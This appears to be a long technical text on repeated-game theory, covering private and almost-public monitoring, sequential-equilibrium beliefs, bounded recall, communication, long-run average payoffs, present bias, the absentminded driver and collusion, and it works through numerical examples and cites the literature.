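Player 1 always gets more from Middle than from Bottom. In the only stage-game equilibrium, player 1 randomises equally between Top and Middle, player 2 randomises equally between W and X, and each gets 3 on average. Yet in the private equilibrium, player 1 starts with Bottom while player 2 randomises between Y and Z, so both get 10.

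A punishment that player 2 doesn't know about deters player 1 from choosing Middle to get 11. The public signal is normally the result of a fair coin toss, but if player 1 chooses Middle against Y or Z, the signal reveals which one player 2 chose. In the second period, player 2 chooses X if the signal matches their own first action and W if it doesn't. After Bottom, the signal matches half the time, so player 1 faces an even mixture of W and X and expects 3. After Middle, the signal always matches, so player 2 always chooses X and player 1 gets at most 1. By deviating, player 1 gains 1 in the first period but loses at least 2 in the second.

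This equilibrium remains after a small change in only the payoffs or only the signal probabilities, but almost any small change in both eliminates it. The only sequential equilibrium is then to play the stage-game equilibrium in both periods.

In the third, more robust example, a player gives up a strictly dominant action. Three players each choose c or d, and player 3 always gets 9 more from d than from c. After the first period, everyone learns how many players chose c. In equilibrium, all three choose c in the first period and play (c, d, d) in the second, which is a stage-game equilibrium that gives player 3 a payoff of 12.

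If player 3 chooses d in the first period instead, the count is two. Player 1, who chose c, believes that player 2 deviated, and player 2 believes the same of player 1. Under the strategies, players 1 and 2 each switch actions after a count of two. Each therefore expects the other to choose c, and responds with d. The result is (d, d, d), and player 3 loses more than the 9 gained earlier. No PPE has a punishment this harsh for player 3, because player 3's payoffs differ by less than 4 across stage-game equilibria.

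The punishment works only because players 1 and 2 don't know who deviated. If they knew, they would expect (d, d, d), and one of them would prefer to choose c. Better information would therefore make everyone worse off, which cannot happen when players are restricted to PPE.

No player randomises in this equilibrium, yet no PPE has the same outcome. The rule that pure-strategy sequential equilibria have the same outcomes as PPE applies only when every signal is possible after every action profile, and here a count of two is impossible when all three players choose c. Mailath and colleagues also construct a version that is robust to small amounts of noise, in which players 1 and 2 choose c with probability 0.9 in the first period.

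### What players may believe

The third example depends on what players believe after something that should never have happened. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives no answer there, because it would mean dividing by zero. A sequential equilibrium therefore specifies beliefs as well as strategies. It has two requirements:

1. After every private history, each player's strategy is a best response given their beliefs.
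2. The beliefs are consistent. This means that they are the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give if players made mistakes with small probabilities, as those probabilities shrink to zero.

To check the beliefs in the example, suppose players 1 and 2 each choose d by mistake with probability ε and player 3 with probability ε². If player 1 chose c and the count is two, the probability that player 2 made the mistake is

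ε(1−ε²) / [ε(1−ε²) + ε²(1−ε)].

This probability is 0.99 when ε = 0.01 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so the beliefs are consistent. They don't need to be so extreme, because a probability of 1/3 is enough to make d a best response.

The one-shot deviation principle carries over to this setting, but only if a player's beliefs at different times are consistent with each other. A small decision tree shows why. Bob puts a coin in a red box with probability 0.9 and in a blue box otherwise. Ann can stop and collect 1, or continue and guess the box, which pays 2 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Her strategy is to stop, and to guess blue if she continues. She learns nothing by continuing, but suppose she would then assign probability 0.9 to the blue box.

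| Ann's plan | Value under her first belief | Value under her second belief |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | Not available |
| Continue and guess blue | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Continue and guess red | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Ann cannot gain from a one-shot deviation. At the start, continuing and then guessing blue is worth 0.2, less than the 1 she gets without deviating. At the second decision, guessing red looks worse to her than guessing blue. But at the start, she would gain 0.8 by changing both decisions.

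The proof of the principle added up one-shot gains, and the intermediate values canceled. Here they don't, because the value of guessing blue is 0.2 in the first comparison and 1.8 in the second. If Ann kept her first belief, her one-shot gains would be −0.8 and then 1.6, which add up to the correct total of 0.8. Consistency ensures that she keeps it, because an accidental decision to continue gives her no information about where the coin is.

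Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992), in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, give a condition that is weaker than full consistency but still sufficient for the principle. For the cancellation to work, a player's later beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from their own earlier beliefs and the others' strategies whenever the later situation can arise from the earlier one. *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game* (2013) uses a requirement of this type, called preconsistency, to find exactly when punishments work in a network whose members monitor each other privately.

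Even with suitable beliefs, the test is harder to apply than for a PPE, because private histories multiply faster than public ones and each comes with its own belief. The secret tests avoid this problem by making players indifferent whatever they believe.

### When the signal is slightly private

So far, all players have seen the same signal. Suppose instead that each partner sees their own copy, and the copies very occasionally differ. Mailath and Morris call this almost-public monitoring. Grim trigger often stops being an equilibrium after this small change, even if it was a strict equilibrium when the signal was public.

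In the noisy partnership, a partner who has just seen a bad signal and switched to defecting might put the chance that the other saw a good signal and is still cooperating at 1 in 1,000. A good signal has probability 0.8 when only one partner defects and 0.1 when both do, so each good signal the first partner now sees multiplies the odds that the other is still cooperating by eight. After five good signals in a row, the probability is 97%.

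At that point, defecting forever is a mistake. With δ = 0.95, it is worth about 0.61, while returning to grim trigger's cooperative state is worth about 0.66. Making the copies more alike doesn't solve the problem. Even if the initial chance that the other was cooperating were one in a million, seven good signals would make it more likely than not.

In the example, such a run follows only about one bad signal in 3,000, so a player who ignored the run would lose very little on average, but grim trigger is no longer an exact equilibrium. Mailath and Morris show that for small differences between the copies, it remains a Nash equilibrium if the good signal is less likely after one defection than after two, since good signals are then further evidence that the other player is defecting. In most partnerships, it is more plausible that the good signal is less likely after two defections than after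 one.

Even then, grim trigger is not a sequential equilibrium, as Mailath (2005) explains in *Repeated Games*. Suppose a player sees a bad signal but mistakenly keeps cooperating, and then sees many good signals. The player will conclude that the partner is cooperating too, but grim trigger requires defection. Another equilibrium has the same outcome, because it differs from grim trigger only in what players do after their own mistakes.

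Being more forgiving doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the partners defect forever only after a second bad signal. A partner who sees a first bad signal after a very long run of good ones is supposed to keep cooperating. But over such a long time, the other has probably seen a bad signal that this partner missed. The new one would then be the other's second, and the other would start defecting, so cooperating no longer makes sense. Mailath and Morris find that this strategy fails however rarely the partners' copies of the signal differ.

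### Strategies with a short memory

These strategies fail because a single disagreement about an old signal can affect play forever. A strategy has bounded recall if, for some fixed number L, the last L signals always determine what it prescribes. Two players using such a strategy are very likely to agree on what it prescribes, since they only need to have seen the same last L signals. Mailath and Morris prove that every strict PPE with bounded recall survives a sufficiently small departure from public monitoring.

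The strategy from Levin's game, which cooperates after a good signal and defects after a bad one, depends only on the latest signal, so it survives for any δ strictly inside its range of 0.71 to 0.87. A strategy that defects for 15 periods after a bad signal does not have bounded recall, even though the punishment has a fixed length. If two partners start the punishment at different times and every signal is bad, they stay out of step forever.

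Mailath and Morris also prove a partial converse. Under some technical conditions, if private signals are varied enough, strict PPE with finitely many states fail when old signals can have lasting effects. Grim trigger then fails even where it survived before. For example, one partner might be able to distinguish two kinds of good signal, one of which suggests that the other partner is cooperating. After a long run of that kind, defecting would again be a mistake.

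Requiring a short memory can limit the cooperation players can sustain. With the partnership's payoffs, Mailath's conditions imply that the one-signal strategy is a strict equilibrium only if δ exceeds 1/(3p − 2q − r), where p, q and r are the probabilities of a good signal after no, one and two defections. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold is exactly 1, so no δ is high enough. Mailath and Morris cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota showing that in some prisoner's dilemmas, bounded recall drastically reduces what partners who always act alike can achieve. However, in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, Mailath and Olszewski obtain a folk theorem for signals that are almost public and nearly reveal the actions.

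But accuracy alone is not enough. Suppose each partner sees the other's action with a small, independent chance of error. If both are certain to cooperate in the first period, a partner who sees a defection knows it is an error. The other probably saw nothing wrong, so there is no reason to start punishing, and grim trigger fails. Mailath and Morris describe Sekiguchi's 1997 solution, in which each partner secretly chooses at the start between grim trigger and always defecting. An apparent defection may then be real, so it is worth responding to. This works only if δ is not too close to 1, but Sekiguchi extends it to more patient players by treating the game as several separate games played in rotation.

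### Telling each other what they saw

In the model of McLean and colleagues, players can talk to each other. Each player sees a private signal and then sends a public message. The messages form a public history, so players can use public strategies again and ignore their beliefs about the others' past.

It is hard to get players to report honestly. Under grim trigger, a partner who sees a bad signal would rather not report it, since the report might end cooperation. The partners can address this by punishing conflicting reports more severely than two bad ones. If both report a good signal, they continue to cooperate. If both report a bad signal, a public lottery starts permanent defection with probability 0.6. If their reports differ, permanent defection starts immediately.

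When the copies rarely differ, a partner who sees a bad signal expects the other to report a bad signal too. Telling the truth then leads to punishment with probability 0.6, while lying makes punishment almost certain. After a good signal, lying would end cooperation for no reason. With δ = 0.95, this arrangement is worth about 0.93 to each partner, and a partner who defects loses about 0.06, measured in one period's payoff.

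That loss makes the equilibrium uniformly strict. The minimum loss η that McLean and colleagues require applies to messages as well as actions. Many earlier folk theorems with communication make players indifferent about what they report. A small private reason to lie could upset such an equilibrium, but not one where a player loses at least η by lying.

The guarantee limits which punishments are possible, because players must also strictly prefer to carry them out. In the partnership, permanent defection meets this requirement if η is at most 1, the dominance margin. If η is 1.5, defecting against a defector isn't better than cooperating by enough, so players need an extra reward for doing it. The formula of McLean and colleagues then implies that no uniformly strict equilibrium can hold a partner's payoff below 0.5, compared with 0 before.

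### A dominant action under any monitoring

Repeating a dominant action requires none of these precautions. If every player has a strictly dominant action and plans to take it after every private history, each player expects the same future actions from the others, whatever she believes they have done or seen. The direct proof of the dominance result therefore works from any point in the game onward.

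The argument doesn't use signals, so it applies whether they are public, slightly private, independent or absent. The strategy forms a sequential equilibrium with any consistent beliefs. The strategy has bounded recall with L = 0, and it remains uniformly strict if players can send messages that everyone ignores.

Private monitoring doesn't rule out other equilibria, but the earlier limits on patience can still apply. In the game where joint cooperation gives 3, always cooperating is still the only equilibrium behavior when δ is below 1/4, whatever the players can see. With a known last period, always cooperating is the only sequential equilibrium at every δ, because beliefs don't affect anyone's choice in that period and the earlier backward reasoning still works. This requires every player to have a dominant action. In the three-player example, only player 3 had one, and the others' confusion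 was enough to make player 3 abandon it.

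## Long-run averages, changing preferences and forgetting

So far, the players have mostly discounted the future at a constant rate and remembered every public signal. If they care only about long-run averages, change their preferences over time or forget what they did, a strategy can pass the one-shot test even though a player could do better by deviating more than once.

### When only the average counts

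Suppose the partners in the original prisoner's dilemma see each other's actions and care only about their long-run average payoff,

lim (1/T) [u_i(a_0) + u_i(a_1) + … + u_i(a_(T−1))] as T grows.

Suppose both partners plan to cooperate in every period, whatever happens, so each gets a long-run average of 2. A partner who defects once gets 3 in that period, but a single period doesn't change an infinite average. The gain from a one-shot deviation is therefore 0 after every history, and the plan passes the one-shot deviation test. But it isn't even a Nash equilibrium, because a partner who always defects gets 3 in every period while the other keeps cooperating.

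The proof of the one-shot principle works only if the part of a deviation's gain that comes after period T shrinks to zero as T grows. Here that part is 1 for every T, and every one-shot gain is 0. Any pair of strategies that ignore the past passes the one-shot test, including cooperating only in even periods.

Even a million defections leave the long-run average unchanged. In *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability*, Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2015) study games in which players take turns moving along a graph. They prove that if a strategy profile has no profitable one-shot deviation after any history, it also has no profitable deviation with finitely many departures. The standard argument, which undoes the departures one by one starting with the last, works without discounting. It fails only for deviations that have no last departure.

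A one-player game shows the same problem more simply. In each period the player can stay or leave. Staying forever pays 1, and leaving at any time pays 0. The plan to leave at every opportunity passes the one-shot test, because staying for one more period and then leaving still pays 0. *More On Extensive Form Games* has a version in which the player chooses a or b in every period and gets 1 only by choosing a infinitely often, and always choosing b also passes the test.

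### Continuity at infinity

A condition called continuity at infinity excludes these cases. It requires that for every ε > 0 there is a number K such that

|u_i(x) − u_i(y)| < ε for every player i,

whenever x and y are two courses of play that agree in the first K periods. In other words, the distant future hardly matters. In the partnership with δ = 0.95, K = 117 is enough for ε = 0.01. In the game of staying or leaving, no K is enough for any ε below 1, because a player who stays for K periods and then leaves gets 0, while one who stays forever gets 1.

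Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, prove that a weaker condition is enough when players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Take courses of play x_1, x_2, … that agree with x for longer and longer. Lower semicontinuity requires

u_i(x) ≤ lim inf u_i(x_n),

so the payoff may jump down in the limit, but not up. If an endless deviation is profitable, a player can then cut it off late enough for it to remain profitable, and the one-shot test already rules out profitable deviations that end.

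If the payoffs are reversed, so that leaving gives 1 and staying forever gives 0, continuity at infinity still fails, but the payoff now jumps down and the test works. The plan to stay forever fails the test because leaving at once raises the payoff from 0 to 1.

Long-run averages can jump in both directions, as Brihaye and colleagues note. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting for T periods and then cooperating is worth 2 for every T, but defecting forever is worth 3. The test fails because of this upward jump. In the other direction, cooperating for T periods and then defecting forever is worth 3, but cooperating forever is worth only 2.

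Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger give a counterexample in which the two players even have the same payoffs. They take turns, and each can stop the game or continue. Stopping at move w gives both players 1/w if w is even and −1/w if it is odd, and never stopping gives both 1. Player 1, who has the odd moves, always continues, and player 2 always stops, so both get 1/2. If player 2 continues once, the game ends two moves later with only 1/4, so no one-shot deviation raises a player's payoff. But player 2 would get 1 by always continuing.

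The one-shot deviation principle needs no continuity condition if each player moves only finitely often in any course of play, as in a game with a known last period. Abramsky and Winschel (2018), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, also prove a version without continuity, for profiles that bring the game to an end from every point. But they define subgame perfection in terms of single choices, and their model assigns no payoff to endless play, so their theorem doesn't exclude the endless deviation in the counterexample above. This hardly matters in the dollar auction they analyse, where both bidders pay their highest bids but only one wins the prize, because endless bidding would only add to the losses.

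### When no equilibrium exists

Some theorists use a solution concept called weak subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires only that strategies pass the one-shot test. One reason is that a subgame perfect equilibrium may not exist with average payoffs.

Brihaye and colleagues give an example in which two players take turns and each can either pass or end the game. Player 1 most wants player 2 to end it, then to end it herself, and least wants endless passing. Player 2 most wants endless passing, then to end the game himself, and least wants player 1 to end it. The profile in which player 1 always passes and player 2 always ends the game satisfies the one-shot test. If player 2 passes once, he ends the game a turn later and gets the same payoff, so he can gain only by passing forever.

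The game has no subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. In such an equilibrium, play would have to end eventually from every point, because otherwise player 1 would gain by ending it. Player 2 would rather end the game himself than have player 1 end it, so once player 1 passes, player 2 must end the game, either at once or on a later turn. Player 1 likes this outcome best, so she always passes. But then player 2 does better by passing forever, which contradicts the requirement that play ends.

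*The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) gives a new, shorter proof that a weak equilibrium always exists in games of this kind with average payoffs. Researchers use a different method to find the true equilibria. They assign each position a minimum payoff that the player moving there would accept, calculate what that player could secure if the others also insist on their minimums, and raise the minimums until they stop changing. A course of play is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium if it meets all the minimums. In the passing game, the minimums rise until no course of play can meet them.

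### A player who keeps postponing

A present-biased player gives extra weight to today's payoff. In the standard model, a payoff t periods from now counts βδ^t times as much as one today, where β is less than 1. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, so the player halves all future payoffs in addition to ordinary discounting. In every period, the player can give up 6 to receive 8 in the next period.

Investing today is worth

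−6 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 8 = −2.2.

Seen from today, investing tomorrow is worth

0.5 × (−0.95 × 6 + 0.95² × 8) = 0.76.

The strategy "never invest" passes the one-shot test, because at every date investing once loses 2.2 by the player's preferences at that date. But by today's preferences, the player would gain 15.2 from a plan to invest in every period from tomorrow on. When tomorrow comes, the player would again rather wait one more period before starting.

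The proof of the principle fails because its intermediate values no longer cancel. Tomorrow's investment is worth 0.76 under today's preferences and −2.2 under tomorrow's. This difference violates the consistency condition in Ray's version of the principle.

A common reply, which goes back to Strotz, is to treat the player in each period as a separate player, or self. Today's self can't choose tomorrow's action, so no self can carry out the plan to invest from tomorrow on. A strategy is a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium if no self gains by changing only its own action. Each self moves once, so the one-shot test covers every deviation a self can make.

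This reply is convincing when the player cannot commit. If the player can sign a standing order today for the later payments, the longer plan becomes available, and the test does not detect a gain of 15.2.

Treating the selves as players also allows more than one equilibrium. Suppose the player follows the rule "invest until the first lapse, then never again". A self that invests loses 2.2 on its own investment but preserves the later ones, worth 15.2, so it gains 13, while a self that lapses gets 0. The rule therefore passes the test, and every self prefers following it to never investing. Today's self would still most prefer to skip its own investment and have the later selves start investing tomorrow.

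### Present bias in repeated games

Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, study these preferences in repeated games with perfect monitoring. In the original partnership, a defector under grim trigger gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later period, so cooperation requires

2βδ/(1−δ) ≥ 1.

Without present bias this holds when δ is at least 1/3. With β = 0.5, δ must be at least 1/2.

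The bias does far more harm when signals are noisy. In the noisy partnership, a bad signal must lower later payoffs by twice as much when β = 0.5, so false alarms reduce each partner's payoff by 2 per period instead of 1. Joint cooperation earns each partner only 2 per period, so partners who always act alike and don't randomise can't sustain cooperation at any δ.

Chade and colleagues also show that a repeated game can create the same conflict between selves as the investment problem. In their prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation gives each player 1, joint defection gives 0, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. With β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7, they construct an equilibrium with this path:

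| Period | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 2 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 2 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | −1 |
| 4 onward | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 |

If player 2 cooperates in period 2 instead, both players cooperate from then on. Player 2 therefore gains 1 in period 2 by defecting as planned and loses 2 in period 3. In period 2, player 2 multiplies the later loss by βδ = 2/7 to get 4/7, so defecting is worthwhile. In period 1, both periods lie in the future, so player 2 discounts the loss relative to the gain by δ alone. The loss then counts as 12/7 against a gain of 1, and player 2 would rather plan to cooperate in period 2.

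The conflict arises because the strategies reward player 2 for deviating. Chade and colleagues say that an equilibrium has the punishment property if no deviation raises the deviator's continuation value. A player can then benefit from deviating only through an immediate gain, and the self who acts gives that gain more weight than any earlier self does. If the gain is too small to tempt that self, no earlier self would plan the deviation either. Strategies that pass the one-shot test therefore also withstand longer deviations, even when each self can choose the whole future plan.

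The players can always arrange this. In the example, they can respond to player 2's cooperation in period 2 by defecting forever. In general, they can support any Strotz–Pollak equilibrium path by responding to each deviation by playing the deviator's worst equilibrium, as in Abreu's simple strategy profiles. The investor can't do the same, because the return of 8 is part of the problem and not another player's response.

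When players are present-biased, more patience doesn't always enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs. In one game with δ = 0.7, raising β from 11/21 to 12/21 eliminates a player's lowest equilibrium payoff. This can't happen in the prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection holds players to their minmax payoffs. Bernergård's *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players* extends Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem to these players.

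### A forgetful player

Suppose a player chooses left or right twice. At the second choice, the player knows it is the second but doesn't remember what they chose first. The payoff is 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice, and 0 otherwise.

The strategy "left both times" passes the one-shot test, although the player would gain by changing both choices. At the first choice, the player expects to choose left later, so switching to right would give a payoff of 0. At the second, the player believes that the first choice was left, so switching would again give 0.

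If the player had a perfect memory, the strategy would fail the test at the second choice after choosing right, because choosing right again gives a payoff of 2 and choosing left gives 0. The one-shot gains would be −1 at the first choice and 2 at the second, which add up to the true gain of 1. The forgetful player can't evaluate that history separately because they can't distinguish it from having chosen left.

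The example has the same structure as one in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). They note that the one-shot principle holds with perfect recall and suitable beliefs but can fail when players forget. However, a player who can adopt a new plan at the first choice and remember the plan, though not the action, will choose right twice.

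### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example involves a driver on a road with two identical exits. Leaving at the first gives a payoff of 0, leaving at the second gives 4, and missing both gives 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember having passed one.

If the driver continues at each exit with probability p, the expected payoff is

4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

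The best choice is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3. A driver who follows this plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so on arriving at an exit, the driver should believe it is the first with probability 0.6. If the driver could then choose a new probability for this exit and any later one, the best choice would be 1/3. The driver therefore wants to abandon the original plan despite having learned nothing unexpected.

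The conflict disappears if the driver can change only the current action and assumes that every other decision follows the original plan. Leaving is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, for an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to deviate. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal strategy passes this modified one-shot test. The choice between left and right shows that a strategy can pass it without being optimal.

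In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein respond to several proposed solutions. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the modified test is the only correct approach, since a driver at one exit controls only what happens there. In their view, the driver can coordinate the two decisions only before the journey. In the left–right problem, the player should therefore choose the best plan in advance, and can use the test only to confirm that there is no reason to depart from it later.

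Gilboa instead models the driver as two agents who are equally likely to act first. This gives the same answer, p = 2/3, but adds an equilibrium in which one agent leaves and the other continues. That equilibrium is worth 2, which a single driver can't achieve without telling the exits apart. Lipman describes another approach in which the driver expects a new decision to apply at later exits too. The only plan the driver would then never revise is p = 4/9, worth about 1.19.

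Piccione and Rubinstein see no reason to rule out any of these assumptions in general. They argue that the standard description of a game does not specify what a forgetful player can control. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) later defended the modified test, noting that the restriction to one action at a time does not affect outcomes when players have perfect recall.

For forgetful players, the one-shot test can rule out a strategy but can't prove that it is optimal. Even ruling one out requires an assumption about what happens if the same decision comes up again.

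### What remains of the dominance result

The direct proof of the dominance result compares payoffs period by period, so it still works with long-run averages. But the equilibrium is no longer strict. In the modified partnership, where cooperation is dominant, a partner who defects only in periods 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on still averages 2, the same as one who always cooperates.

Present bias doesn't affect the result either. The dominant action gives a higher payoff in the current period and has no effect on later ones, so every self prefers it whatever the values of β and δ. Today's self would also want later selves to choose it.

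This requires the gains and losses from an action to arrive in the same period. The payoff from defecting is 2 lower in the modified partnership than in the original, perhaps because of a fine. If the enforcer collects this fine one period later, a defector gains 1 now and pays 2 in the next period. With δ = 0.95, an ordinary partner discounts the fine to 1.9 and cooperates, but a partner with β = 0.5 discounts it to 0.95 and defects.

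The proof needs two conditions to cover forgetful players. Each period's payoff must depend only on that period's actions, which isn't true in the left–right problem. The same action must also be dominant at all the points the player might confuse. If cooperation were dominant in even periods and defection in odd ones, a player who lost count couldn't follow the strategy. When both conditions hold, the player needs to remember only which action is dominant.

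Grim trigger requires more memory, since a partner who has forgotten the earlier signals doesn't know whether to cooperate. Remembering one's own past actions gives no advantage in a PPE, so the one-shot test still works for a player who forgets them but remembers the signals.

### Several players deviating together

The forgetful player resembles a team of two people with the same interests, each making one of the choices. If both choose left, neither can gain alone, but they would gain by switching together. The one-shot test doesn't cover such joint deviations, even when every player discounts payoffs in the ordinary way and has a perfect memory. An equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time, so this isn't a flaw in the principle.

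Dominant actions don't rule out joint gains either. Suppose two suppliers can be honest or cheat, and an honest one receives a reward for reporting a cheat. One supplier's payoffs are:

| | Other is honest | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 4 |
| Cheat | 1 | 3 |

Honesty is dominant with a margin of 1, so honesty after every history is a PPE at every δ. But each player gets 3 if both cheat, instead of 2 if both are honest. An agreement to cheat would fail in a single period, because each would rather report the other. If they see each other's actions, they can sustain the agreement by threatening to return to honesty forever after a report. A player who reports gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later period, so the agreement is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2.

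Someone who wants to prevent collusion therefore has to examine groups separately. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) does this for participants who might jointly leak information to a buyer. For a group S that has not yet leaked by period t, any deviation whose first successful leak comes in period τ is worth

δ^(τ−t) [Λ_τ(S) − κ(S)]

compared with staying honest. Here Λ_τ(S) is what the group gains from the leak, and κ(S) is the cost of exposure. One leak is enough to give the buyer everything the group can reveal, so the analysis needs to consider only when the first leak happens, not every possible sequence of leaks. The group has no profitable deviation if the cost is at least as large as the gain at every date. But this condition has to hold for every group that might form, and ten participants can form 1,013 groups of two or more.
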